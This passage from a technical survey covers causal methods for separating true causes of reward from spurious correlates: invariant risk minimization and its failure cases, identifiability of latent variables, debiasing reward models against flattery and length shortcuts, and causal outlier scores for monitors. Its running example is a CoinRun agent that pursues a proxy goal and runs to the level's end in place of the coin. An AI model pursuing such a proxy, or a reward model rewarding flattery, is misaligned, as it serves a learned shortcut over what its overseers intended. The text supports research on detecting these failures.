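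Zhang and colleagues proved that an agent can discard everything except these ancestors and still have all the information it needs to predict its rewards in any environment of the family. Their proof assumes that the environments differ by interventions on single variables. The search must still test every subset and is still restricted to linear relations.

In a small test with three variables, the third was a noisy copy of the second's previous value. The search used data from three environments and dropped the third variable. When the researchers set that variable to new values, a predictor using the other two was unaffected, but the errors of a predictor using all three grew without limit.

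For images, Zhang and colleagues used neural networks instead of a list of variables. One network extracts what all the environments have in common, and others extract what is specific to each environment. The networks are trained to predict the next image from both parts and the reward from the common part. A classifier is trained to identify an image's environment from the common part, while the network that extracts this part is trained to make that as difficult as possible. The researchers trained the networks on a simulated running robot with two background colours and tested them with new colours. The method predicted the robot's movements better than a network trained on the pooled data. They point out that a single training environment isn't enough to separate what is causal from what isn't.

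The difference between parents and ancestors also matters for a monitor. If runs began with the pole already falling fast, a detector that measured only position and angle would at first detect nothing unusual. In CoinRun, the end wall is an ancestor of reward, so a detector that measured all the ancestors could detect the displaced coin by comparing its position with the wall's. But it would also react to many harmless changes, because nearly everything solid in a level is an ancestor. It would also miss the displaced flag in the coin-and-flag game, since the flag blocks nothing.

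### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that works directly on images. Their approach, invariant risk minimization, splits a predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. Training looks for a representation that allows one classifier to be the best possible in every environment at once:

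$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. If the features include the score display, the best classifier differs between A and B, so the constraint excludes those features.

This problem is very hard to solve, because checking the constraint means training a new classifier for every candidate representation. The practical version replaces the classifier with a single multiplier, fixed at 1, and adds a penalty:

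$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

The gradient measures how quickly the loss in one environment would change if we scaled all the predictions slightly up or down. It is zero when no such rescaling would reduce the loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy. In the score example, the predictor $0.8\,X_2$ would improve in A if multiplied by 0.83 and in B if multiplied by 1.11, so both environments contribute to its penalty. The predictor $X_1$ has no penalty in either environment. Any linear predictor that gives the display any weight has a penalty in at least one of the two.

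The best-known test is Colored MNIST, a set of red and green digits in which the task is to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, so it was a better predictor than shape in both. In the test environment the link reversed, and colour matched the label in only 10% of the images.

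| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The method performed nearly as well as the model trained without colour, although its training didn't identify colour as the problem. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, and that difference was enough for the method to learn to rely less on colour.

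### Failures of invariance training

Real data sets may have far more unstable features than environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a model in which the label determines the averages of two groups of features. One group behaves the same way in every environment, and the other varies. If the observations are a linear mixture of these features, invariant risk minimization finds the right predictor only when there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses only the varying features has a lower training loss than the best invariant one.

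The result is worse without the restriction to linear mixtures. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that nearly minimises the practical objective and behaves almost exactly like the ideal predictor on the training data. On data far from the training environments, it behaves like an ordinarily trained one, and its accuracy is close to zero if the correlations are reversed there. Training may not find such a predictor, but the objective barely penalises it. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a guarantee that required many environments, but they reported that two were often enough in practice.

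The simplified penalty can select the wrong predictor even with unlimited data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces Colored MNIST to two bits and a label of 1 or −1. The first bit, which represents the digit's shape, disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The second, which represents colour, disagrees 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% of the time in the test environment.

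| Predictor | Loss in training environments | Loss in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant risk minimization, full constraint | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Invariant risk minimization, single multiplier | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version did worse on the test environment than ordinary training did. Its predictor is slightly too confident when the two bits agree and not confident enough when they disagree. For example, when the first bit is 1 and the second is −1, the correct average label is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other, but the prediction is 0.29. Multiplying every prediction by the same number can't correct both errors, because one requires larger predictions and the other smaller ones. The gradient is therefore zero in both environments, although the predictor depends on the unstable bit. In this example,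 all three predictors still choose the same label for every input and differ only in confidence. Kamath and colleagues showed that the problem can persist even with infinitely many environments.

Neural networks can also satisfy the constraint by representing each environment with different feature values. Invariance requires the same features to predict the same outcome in each environment, so it doesn't constrain features that never take the same values in two environments. In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a version of Colored MNIST that allows this solution. In one training environment, 90% of the images have the first label, and in the other only 10% do. A network can therefore be right 90% of the time by recognising the environment alone, compared with 75% for the digit's shape. The images have three colours,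 which indicate both the environment and the label. When colour and label were strongly linked, the accuracy of invariant risk minimization in the test environment dropped sharply. Making both labels equally common in each environment did not solve the problem.

Guo and colleagues added a second penalty that makes images with the same label have similar features in every environment, so that the features overlap again. This improved the results considerably. An agent trained on forest and desert versions of a game could find the same loophole if reward were much more common in one version.

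### Replies and recent tests

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023) defended the original idea in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* by proving that an exact solution of the constrained problem minimises the loss in the worst possible environment. The proof doesn't assume linear relations or a particular causal graph. Its main condition is that any relation that is stable across the training environments must be stable across all environments. The training data must also cover all values of the stable features. But the first condition is nearly what one wants to find out, and Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that nobody yet knows which training environments satisfy it in their general setting. Their proof also doesn't apply to the practical penalty, in which Kamath and colleagues found problems.

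The most encouraging recent evidence comes from text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) created shortcuts in three collections of texts, using three methods in each. They let the label determine which extra words appeared, let a hidden common cause influence both the words and the label, or selected texts so that a feature and the label went together. The shortcut's strength differed between two training environments, and they reversed the shortcut in the test. Invariant risk minimization beat ordinary training on this test in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on familiar data, where the shortcut still worked.

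They also tested the method on a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. On data where the correlation was reversed, the method raised average accuracy across ten pairs of professions from 43.35% to 78.78%. It was less successful with actors' names in film reviews. A weak penalty left accuracy almost unchanged and reduced the effect of misleading names only a little. A strong penalty removed most of that effect but lowered accuracy from 73.9% to 70.4%. The names may already have carried associations from the language model's earlier training.

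These results are consistent with the earlier failures. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only one linear layer on top of it, which leaves much less room for loopholes than training a large network. They also designed the environments to differ in how strong the shortcut was. They describe an earlier study by Dranker and colleagues in which the method helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when they were built to differ in a known bias. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) likewise concludes that the method's advantage outside controlled tests is limited, because it depends on the amount of data and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is.

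### When a correlate stands in for a missing cause

Discarding every unstable predictor can be a mistake if some of the causes are unobserved. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, give an example with two causes, of which only $C_2$ is observed:

$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad X = C_1 - C_2 + \text{noise}$$

$X$ has no effect on $Y$, but it carries information about the missing cause $C_1$. If all the causes and noises have a variance of 1, a predictor that uses $C_2$ alone has an average squared error of 2, and one that also uses $X$ has an error of 1.5. If a fault then adds noise of variance $v$ to $X$, the second predictor's error rises to $1.5 + v/4$, so using $X$ makes predictions worse once $v$ exceeds 2.

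A shift in the average of $C_1$ changes the relation between the outcome and every combination of the observed variables. Invariant causal prediction therefore finds no stable predictors, even though the mechanism that produces the outcome has not changed.

Zuo and Wang's method learns when to use the correlate. It fits one predictor for each subset of variables, using all the training data, and measures how well each predictor performs in each environment. It also calculates simple statistics of each environment's inputs, such as standard deviations and correlations. It then learns to predict the best subset from these statistics. After deployment, it calculates the same statistics for a batch of new inputs and chooses a predictor without knowing any outcomes.

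In one test, they predicted bicycle rentals in Washington from four weather variables and treated each of 730 days as an environment. The method had an average squared error of 33.78, compared with 35.08 for ordinary regression on all four variables. Invariant causal prediction reported no causes, so it could only predict the average, with an error of 47.44. A more flexible model, in which every coefficient could change with the day's statistics, had the lowest error, 30.37. In a second test, on census data about income, the improvement over ordinary regression was tiny.

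Choosing the subset resembles a monitor's task, since both depend on noticing from unlabelled observations that a correlate has stopped being reliable. The method can learn this only if some training environments disrupt the correlate, and even then some shifts are impossible to tell apart. Adding noise to the hidden cause $C_1$ makes $X$ more informative about the outcome, while adding the same amount to $X$ itself makes it less informative. Yet the observed variables have the same distribution in both cases. Zuo and Wang conclude that no rule based on those variables can choose correctly both times, and the same limit applies to a novelty detector.

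In CoinRun, the coin is usually outside the agent's field of view, so running right is a sensible guess about where it is. The mistake is to keep running right after the coin has come into view somewhere else.

### Why standard CoinRun levels are not enough

Suppose that we sort the standard training levels into two environments, one with short levels and one with long levels. The positions of the coin and the wall differ a great deal between the two, but the coin is always next to the wall, so two rules predict the reward perfectly in both:

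- The reward is 10 when the character is at the coin.
- The reward is 10 when the character is one tile to the left of the wall.

A test of subsets that allowed such rules would accept both the subset with the character's and coin's positions and the subset with the character's and wall's positions. Only the character's position is in both subsets, so the procedure would identify neither the coin nor the wall as a cause. In invariant risk minimization, both rules have zero loss and zero penalty, so the objective doesn't favour either. Grunenwald and colleagues found the equivalent for text, where the method was no better than ordinary training when the shortcut was equally strong in both environments.

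Using more levels, or sorting them by background or difficulty, would not help as long as the generator follows the same placement rule. Two random halves of the data would be even less informative, because they have the same distribution. Sorting by the outcome could make things worse. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting data on an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation. A novelty detector that ranked features by their stability across these environments would rank the wall as highly as the coin.

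If a second environment contained displaced coins, only the rule about the coin would hold there, and the rule about the wall would fail. But ordinary training would then tend to favour the coin too, as it did when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of levels. Touching the coin completely determines the reward, so a predictor that uses the coin can reach zero error in both environments. Comparing environments helps most when the cause is a noisier predictor than the correlate, as in Colored MNIST, where ordinary training would favour the colour however many images it received. When the cause completely determines the outcome, invariant risk minimization can fail, and *DeconDTN-Toolkit* describes a modified version by Ahuja and colleagues that addresses this case. For CoinRun, the useful step is to obtain levels with a different rule for placing the coin, for instance by building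 levels that separate the possible goals.

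## Recovering causal variables from images and text

The methods in the last two sections mostly choose causes from a list of variables. De Haan and colleagues' masks, for example, hide or reveal variables that are already separated. But an agent in CoinRun receives each image as 12,288 numbers, and a reward model for a chatbot receives text. Someone has to recover the latent variables behind the pixels or words before asking which of them cause reward. Causal representation learning studies how to do this. Its central question is when the variables are identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine them, up to harmless changes such as renaming or rescaling.

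### Why unlabelled data are not enough

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a model as identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. One of its counterexamples is a simulated coin toss, in which a computer draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and reports heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. No algorithm can distinguish these two settings from the results of the tosses, however many there are.

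Latent variables have a similar problem. Suppose that the images of a game depend on two independent quantities, the height of a platform, $s_1$, and the brightness of the sky, $s_2$. Both have a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

The new variables are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. This is because the joint density,

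$$p(s_1, s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2},$$

depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change. Since $u_1$ and $u_2$ together determine $s_1$ and $s_2$, a model built on the rotated variables can produce exactly the same images. A monitor meant to watch the platform could therefore end up watching $u_1$. If the sky brightened by three standard deviations, $u_1$ would rise by about 2.1, just as it would if the platform rose by three.

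Variables are easier to recover from a linear mixture if they aren't Gaussian. For example, two independent uniform variables fill a square. After a 45-degree rotation, the square stands on one corner, and the range of the rotated variable $u_2$ depends on $u_1$, so the two are no longer independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this dependence to find the original directions.

But images depend on their variables nonlinearly, so the problem returns. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes a construction that stretches each variable until it is Gaussian, rotates the result and then reverses the stretching. The new variables are independent and have the original distributions, but each is a mixture of the old ones.

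Another way to construct independent variables, which *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) calls the Darmois construction, doesn't require the true ones. It replaces the first observed number with its percentile in the data, then the second with its percentile among observations with the same first number, and so on. The results are independent whatever produced the data, and starting with a different number generally gives different results. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) explains that Hyvärinen and Pajunen used a construction of this kind in 1999 to prove that independent variables always exist but are far from unique.

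*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2018) proved a similar impossibility result for methods that try to give each factor behind an image its own variable. These methods can't succeed in general without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. The methods produced the statistical properties that their training encouraged, but picking out the models with well-separated factors seemed to require labels. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), came to the same conclusion with over 14,000 models and eight data sets.

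A network may still happen to find the right variables, because its architecture favours some solutions over others. But a monitor can't confirm that it has found them using unlabelled data alone.

### How a change reveals a variable

Data from a second environment can settle the matter. Suppose that the mean height of the platform is 2 in environment B instead of 0, and nothing else differs from environment A. If the same invertible function turns the variables into an image $x$ in both environments, its effect on the probability density cancels in the ratio:

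$$\log \frac{p_B(x)}{p_A(x)} = \log \frac{p_B(s_1, s_2)}{p_A(s_1, s_2)} = 2 s_1 - 2$$

A classifier trained to tell which environment an image came from estimates the left side. The right side is the platform's height, apart from scale and offset, so the classifier recovers the height without height labels. But if the means of both variables had risen by 2, the log ratio would be $2s_1 + 2s_2 - 4$, which reveals only the sum of the two variables. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that log ratios of this kind underlie many published identifiability results, which differ in the changes they require.

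Squires and colleagues studied latent variables that affect one another linearly and are mixed linearly to produce the observations. They assume at least one intervention on each latent variable. If every intervention is perfect, meaning that it cuts the variable off from its parents, the variables are identifiable up to their order and scale, as Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) note in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*. The guarantee is weaker for soft interventions, which change a variable's mechanism without removing its parents' influence. Each recovered variable may then be mixed with its ancestors, according to Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*. In that case the data show which variables are ancestors of which, but not which arrows are direct, which would be a serious limitation for anyone looking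 for the parents of reward.

Two methods by Lippe and colleagues use recordings over time instead of separate environments. CITRIS requires a record of which variables someone intervened on at each step, and recovers the parts of those variables that the interventions affect. BISCUIT doesn't need this record, but it assumes that at any moment the agent is either interacting with a given variable or not, as when a robot's hand touches a drawer, and that the pattern of interaction over time differs between variables.

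Ng, Xie and colleagues assume much less about how the mechanisms change. Several mechanisms can change at once, the interventions can be soft, and their targets can be unknown. The observations can be any smooth, invertible function of the latent variables. But the method needs many environments with sufficiently different mechanisms. It also assumes that each variable is a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise, whose size may also depend on the parents. The relations can't all be linear.

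The guarantee covers the whole causal graph. Each variable is identifiable except for possible mixing with its "surrounding parents", which are those of its parents that are also parents of all its children. For a graph with $n$ variables, the number of environments needed is at least

$$3n + 3e + t - 2k + 1$$

Here $e$ is the number of pairs of variables that remain dependent once all the others are known, $t$ is the number of triangles those pairs form, and $k$ is the number of variables without children. Two unrelated variables need 3 environments, a chain $Z_1 \to Z_2 \to Z_3$ needs 14, and two causes with a common effect need 18. Ng, Xie and colleagues tested the method only in simulations with three latent variables. In the chain, it recovered $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ cleanly, while its estimate of $Z_3$ also depended on $Z_2$, as the theory allows.

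Stronger assumptions about structure can make up for a lack of environments. Zhang, Wang and Gu proved that discrete latent variables are generally identifiable from a single distribution if each observed variable depends on only a few of them. This condition fits an exam in which each question requires a few skills. It fits a game image less well, because objects move and almost any pixel can depend on any object's position. The result also excludes a negligible set of special cases, which could include a rule under which two features always occur together.

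*TRACE* (Fan, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) uses labelled recordings of a system under several rules of movement. It recovers the latent variables up to order and a monotonic transformation of each. In a new recording, it estimates how strongly each known rule applies at each moment, for instance as a car gradually enters a turn. These estimates correlated with the true values at up to 0.99. The method could help monitor changes in dynamics, but it wouldn't help with CoinRun's displaced coin, because the rules of movement stay the same.

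### Variables that the agent can control

An agent's own actions are the most convenient source of changes. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) gives the example of a lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. The agent can isolate each property by pressing its switch and comparing the result with what happens when nobody touches the lamp.

Their method, Action-Controllable Factorization, makes this comparison with images. Let $T(x' \mid x, a)$ be the probability density of the next image $x'$ when the agent takes action $a$ after image $x$, and let $a_0$ be the action of doing nothing. If $a$ affects only variable $j$, the contributions of all the other variables cancel:

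$$\log \frac{T(x' \mid x, a)}{T(x' \mid x, a_0)} = \log \frac{T(s'_j \mid s, a)}{T(s'_j \mid s, a_0)}$$

The method learns these ratios by training classifiers to distinguish the effects of different actions. The accompanying theorem guarantees that each variable is identifiable up to order and an invertible transformation, under these main assumptions:

- The image is a smooth, invertible function of the state.
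- For every variable, some action makes it behave differently from how it would if the agent did nothing.
- The learned solution is sparse, so that each action's effect shows up in at most one learned variable.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that their classifiers encourage sparse solutions, but the theorem takes sparsity for granted.

In tests on images from three small grid worlds, the method separated the controllable variables better than the existing methods it was compared with. In DoorKey, the most difficult of the three, the agent has to pick up a key and open a door. Each learned variable explained on average 57% of the variation in the true variable it matched. The door's position is chosen at the start of each episode and then stays fixed, and the method failed to identify its vertical coordinate. A competing method partly identified the door's position because it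 also used the sparse dependencies between variables, which doesn't require the agent to control them.

### What a CoinRun agent could recover

The coin in CoinRun resembles the door in DoorKey. The generator places it before the level starts, and the agent can't move it.

| Assumption | What is identifiable | In standard CoinRun levels |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect intervention on each variable, with linear relations | Every variable | The agent can't intervene on the coin, and the images aren't linear |
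| A record of interventions over time (CITRIS) | The parts of variables that interventions affect | Only the character's movement |
| Distinct on-or-off interactions (BISCUIT) | Variables with distinct interactions | The coin and the wall don't respond to the agent |
| Independently controllable variables | Those variables | At most the character's position and speed |
| Many environments with different mechanisms | Every variable, with some mixing | All levels use the same rule for placing the coin |

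Even the entry for controllable variables is optimistic. A jump to the right changes both horizontal and vertical speed, so the action affects more than one variable. The image is also not an invertible function of the state, because it shows only the part of the level around the character.

Running shifts the coin and the wall by the same amount in the image, so the agent's actions provide no evidence that they are separate things. The agent can learn to control its distance from the end of the level, which is the quantity that misled it.

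More environments wouldn't solve this if the coin stayed beside the wall in all of them. Ng, Xie and colleagues assume that the latent variables can take every combination of values. Standard levels violate this assumption because the coin's position is always the wall's position minus one, so the two positions amount to a single variable. One network could calculate this variable from the coin, another from the wall and a third from the average of the two. All three would produce the same numbers in training but different numbers once the coin moved. The network that extracts the variables can therefore make the same mistake as the agent.

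Yi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, extrapolation. Two models can agree on every condition observed so far but disagree on a new one. Yi and colleagues derive criteria under which agreement must extend to unseen conditions, but these criteria also rely on assumptions about how the conditions are related.

Someone who runs the level generator can solve the problem much more easily, by placing coins anywhere, reading their positions from the program and training an ordinary network to find the coin in an image. The impossibility results don't apply, because they concern data without labels. But the labelled images still have to include coins away from the wall, or the network could learn to find the wall and subtract one from its position instead of finding the coin.

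### Recovering a block of variables

A monitor may not need to recover every variable separately. To ignore new backgrounds, it would only need to separate the variables that cause reward, as a group, from the rest. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves results of this kind for reward models trained on text.

The main theorem assumes that the text is an invertible function of latent variables. An observed quantity $S$, the surrogate, stands for a spurious attribute such as the length of an answer. The variables that depend on $S$ form the spurious block, and the largest set of variables independent of $S$ forms the bias-free block. The theorem also assumes that changing $S$ affects the probability of every event that depends on the spurious block. Under these assumptions, the bias-free block is identifiable up to an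 invertible transformation, so each recovered variable may combine several bias-free variables but no spurious ones. Two different values of $S$ can be enough, whereas an earlier result by Kong and colleagues needed at least $2m+1$ values for $m$ spurious variables.

The method, CARD, trains a network to compress each text into two lists of numbers, one for each block, and to reconstruct the text from both. A penalty discourages dependence between the bias-free list and $S$. A reward model then learns people's preferences from the bias-free list alone. In a simulation with known latent variables, the true and recovered blocks predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

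For a test of flattery, the researchers used questions in which the user suggests an answer. In training, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred answers when the user was right and to 20% of the rejected answers when the user was wrong. In a second test, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The researchers then varied both correlations and recorded each reward model's lowest accuracy:

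| Reward model | Added phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Earlier method with an invariance penalty | 54% | 34% |
| Standard | 47% | 31% |
| Random rewards | 49% | 49% |

CARD was clearly the most robust, but it still ranked the wrong answer higher in more than a third of cases under the worst conditions. For the shoe reviews, a reward model trained only on the supposedly spurious block reached 53%, so the two blocks differed less than the theory suggests.

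The theorem's definition of bias-free is also hard to reconcile with a spurious correlate. If the true reward depends only on variables that are independent of $S$, then $S$ can't predict the reward. But a spurious correlate, by definition, predicts reward in the training data. In the flattery data, if users are right and wrong equally often, 80% of the answers with the added phrase are preferred. Correctness is therefore statistically dependent on the phrase, so a strict reading of the definition puts correctness in the spurious block.

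The assumption is more plausible if the surrogate varies independently of quality. For length, the surrogate could be a randomly assigned instruction to write a short or a long answer. But an instruction to be brief also reduces detail. Detail would then depend on the surrogate, so the method would discard it along with the padding, although readers often value it. Real flattery raises a similar difficulty because it may change an answer's content as well as its opening words, for example by endorsing a false claim throughout. Agreement is also the right response when the user is right, so a model that ignored agreement would lose useful information.

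Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues have a second theorem that needs no surrogate. It uses several people's ratings and assumes that each person's reward is a linear function of some subset of the latent variables. If the ratings are varied enough, the variables that everyone uses are identifiable as a block. This block contains exactly the legitimate causes only if everyone cares about all of those causes and no spurious variable influences everyone. If all the raters prefer longer answers, the method can't distinguish length from a true cause. It also can't distinguish flattery from a true cause if everyone likes being agreed with, which is plausible. The experiments tested only the version with a surrogate.

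*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* takes a similar approach but doesn't prove that its two blocks are the right ones. Its method, CausalRM, divides a language model's internal summary of an answer into a causal part with 128 numbers and a non-causal part with 512, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. Training makes it as hard as possible for an adversary to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part. Other terms in the training loss limit the information in each part and require the two together to reconstruct the summary.

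On unfamiliar mathematics problems, CausalRM scored the correct solution higher 85.6% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a standard reward model. A language model trained with CausalRM then solved 89.6% of such problems, compared with 83.1%. CausalRM's predicted rewards also varied less with answer length. When answers were grouped by length, the standard deviation of the groups' average rewards was 0.03, compared with 0.12 and 0.09 for two methods designed to correct for length.

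In the flattery test, the researchers placed a fixed introductory phrase before 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. On test data from the same source, with the phrase added to some answers, their model's accuracy was 1.7 points lower than without this manipulation, while a standard reward model's was 11.4 points lower. The phrase only announced a response and didn't agree with anything the user had said, so the result is better evidence of how the model handles a stock phrase than of how it handles flattery.

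It isn't obvious why the objective would put such a phrase in the non-causal part. The phrase predicts preferences in the training data, so the adversary creates pressure to remove it from the non-causal part, while the causal part benefits from keeping it. The limit on information may help, and removing this limit from both parts cut average accuracy in the flattery test from 70.6% to 46.0%. But the evidence that CausalRM resists a given shortcut comes from testing that shortcut.

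Both methods are also designed to remove the spurious variables, but a monitor needs some of them to detect a decoupling. CARD is not designed to identify the variables in its spurious block. For CoinRun, the background theme would be a better surrogate, provided the generator picks it independently of the layout. The bias-free block would then contain the positions of the character, coin and wall, and the other block would contain only the scenery. A detector given the bias-free block could ignore differences between the training themes and still compare the coin with the wall. The theorem would not cover an entirely new theme, and the block's coordinates would remain arbitrary, which can change novelty scores.

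### Object-based representations

Another option is to build in the assumption that a scene consists of objects. Networks with slots divide an image among a fixed number of short descriptions and learn to reconstruct the image from them, so each description tends to cover one object. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) adds a separate description for the static background, trains the network to predict how the objects will change, and lets the agent learn from these predictions. The agent also estimates which objects matter for its next action. The paper calls this causality, meaning dependency between the descriptions, not causal inference. An agent that had learned to follow a flag could correctly mark the flag as important in that sense.

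Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, tried to recover a game's actual rules. Their method, COMET, has four steps:

1. Record a game being played, including both the images and the contents of the emulator's memory.
2. Detect the objects in the images, and search for simple formulas that link their properties to memory cells. For example, the ball's height might be the value of one cell minus 14.
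3. Search for formulas that predict how each of these cells changes, add any new cells that appear in the formulas, and repeat until none are left.
4. Ask a language model to label the cells with their meaning.

In Pong, the correlation between the opponent's paddle and the ball misled agents into following the paddle. Finding objects doesn't break this correlation, as Dillies and colleagues point out, so an agent with a perfect list of objects can still use the wrong one.

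COMET itself made a related mistake. After about 8,000 steps of play, it had correctly found the memory cells for the visible objects and for the ball's speed, but it also used the ball's vertical speed as the opponent's speed. The two are nearly always equal because the opponent follows the ball, and the search selected this simple formula over the more complicated true rule. In Freeway, COMET built the cars' speed from a memory cell that stays at −1 until the game is over. Altering the cell did not change the cars' speed.

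One proposal is to let COMET intervene in the same way, for instance by changing the ball's speed and checking whether this directly changes the opponent's movement rule. This requires access to the game's memory, which an emulator provides, but a robot in a kitchen has no equivalent.

A preference for simple formulas also wouldn't reliably identify the cause of reward. In the CoinRun training levels, this preference would lead to the right rule, because "the character is at the coin" is slightly simpler than "the character is one tile left of the wall". But in the coin-and-flag game, the rules for the coin and the flag are equally simple, so it couldn't decide between them.

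A list of objects is still more useful to a monitor than a single variable for the end of the level. If the object detector finds coins by their appearance, it will report separate positions for the coin and the wall when the coin is no longer at the wall. A novelty detector can then flag the new combination without information about which of the two causes the reward.

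## Scoring novelty in the estimated variables

Suppose a network already extracts the positions of the coin, the wall and the character from each image, and someone has drawn the causal graph. A monitor still needs a rule for when these positions should raise an alarm. It is usually better to check how unusual each variable's value is given the values of its parents in the graph, because checking each value by itself would, as before, miss the displaced coin.

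### Marginal and conditional outlier scores

Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, define a score for each of these checks. The marginal outlier score of a value $x$ is

$$S(x) = -\log P\big(\tau(X) \ge \tau(x)\big)$$

The function $\tau$ measures how extreme a value is, for example by its distance from the average. The probability is a p-value, the chance that an ordinary observation would be at least as extreme. With natural logarithms, a p-value of 0.01 gives a score of 4.6. The conditional outlier score considers only observations in which the variable's parents have the values just observed:

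$$S(x_j \mid pa_j) = -\log P\big(\tau(X_j) \ge \tau(x_j) \mid PA_j = pa_j\big)$$

Marginal and conditional scores can differ a great deal. Janzing and colleagues studied daily flow at a measuring station in England just below where three rivers meet. On 16 March 2019, the flow was 9.58 standard deviations from its average, but only 2.39 from the value that a linear regression predicted from the stations upstream. The flow was extraordinarily high, but its relationship to the upstream flows was normal. In simulations with 190 random graphs, conditional scores were consistently better than marginal ones at identifying the variables whose mechanisms the researchers had disturbed.

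A displaced coin was impossible in CoinRun's training levels, so its conditional score is infinite. The score becomes finite if we assume that the network's estimate of the coin's position has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 tile. Suppose also that level lengths have a standard deviation of 10 tiles, and that a new level is 5 tiles longer than average but has its coin where it would be in a level of average length.

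| Variable | Score |
|---|---|
| Wall, marginal | 0.5 |
| Coin, marginal | 0 |
| Coin, given the level's length | 14.4 |

The coin's marginal score is as low as possible, but the coin is 5 standard deviations from where the old generator would have put it given the level's length, which the monitor can read from the wall. Contact still depends on the positions in the usual way, and reward still depends on contact in the usual way, so the alarm points to a change in the rule that places coins. A new background would change none of these scores if the network still located the objects correctly.

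This works only because the graph includes the level's length. In a graph with only the parents of reward, the coin would have no parents, so its conditional score would equal its marginal score, 0. Similarly, in the coin-and-flag game, the generator picks one position for both objects, and if the graph leaves out that choice, neither object has a parent. The river graph had such a gap too, because it left out the weather. On 13 March 2019, the scores at all four stations were very high, possibly because of heavy rain.

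In the coin-and-flag game, the monitor can score the coin's position given the flag, even though the flag does not cause it. An arrow in the wrong direction does not harm detection, because $p(f)\,p(c \mid f)$ and $p(c)\,p(f \mid c)$ are the same joint probability, but it does matter for working out which rule changed.

In linear models, a familiar detector already does much of this. Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing (2025), in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, show that the squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum with one term for each mechanism:

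$$x^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}x = \sum_i \frac{n_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $n_i$ is the difference between variable $i$ and its prediction from its parents, and $\sigma_i$ is the usual size of that difference. The displaced coin's score of 200, from the start of this reference, splits into about 1 for the wall and 199 for the coin given the wall. So a detector with the right positions can detect the displaced coin without a graph, and the graph adds an explanation of what went wrong.

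### How outliers spread through a graph

A disturbance in one variable usually affects others downstream. Janzing and colleagues proved a limit on this:

$$P\big(S(Y) \ge c + \Delta \mid S(X) \ge c\big) \le e^{-\Delta}$$

For example, if a cause scores at least 5, the probability that its effect scores at least 8 is at most 5%.

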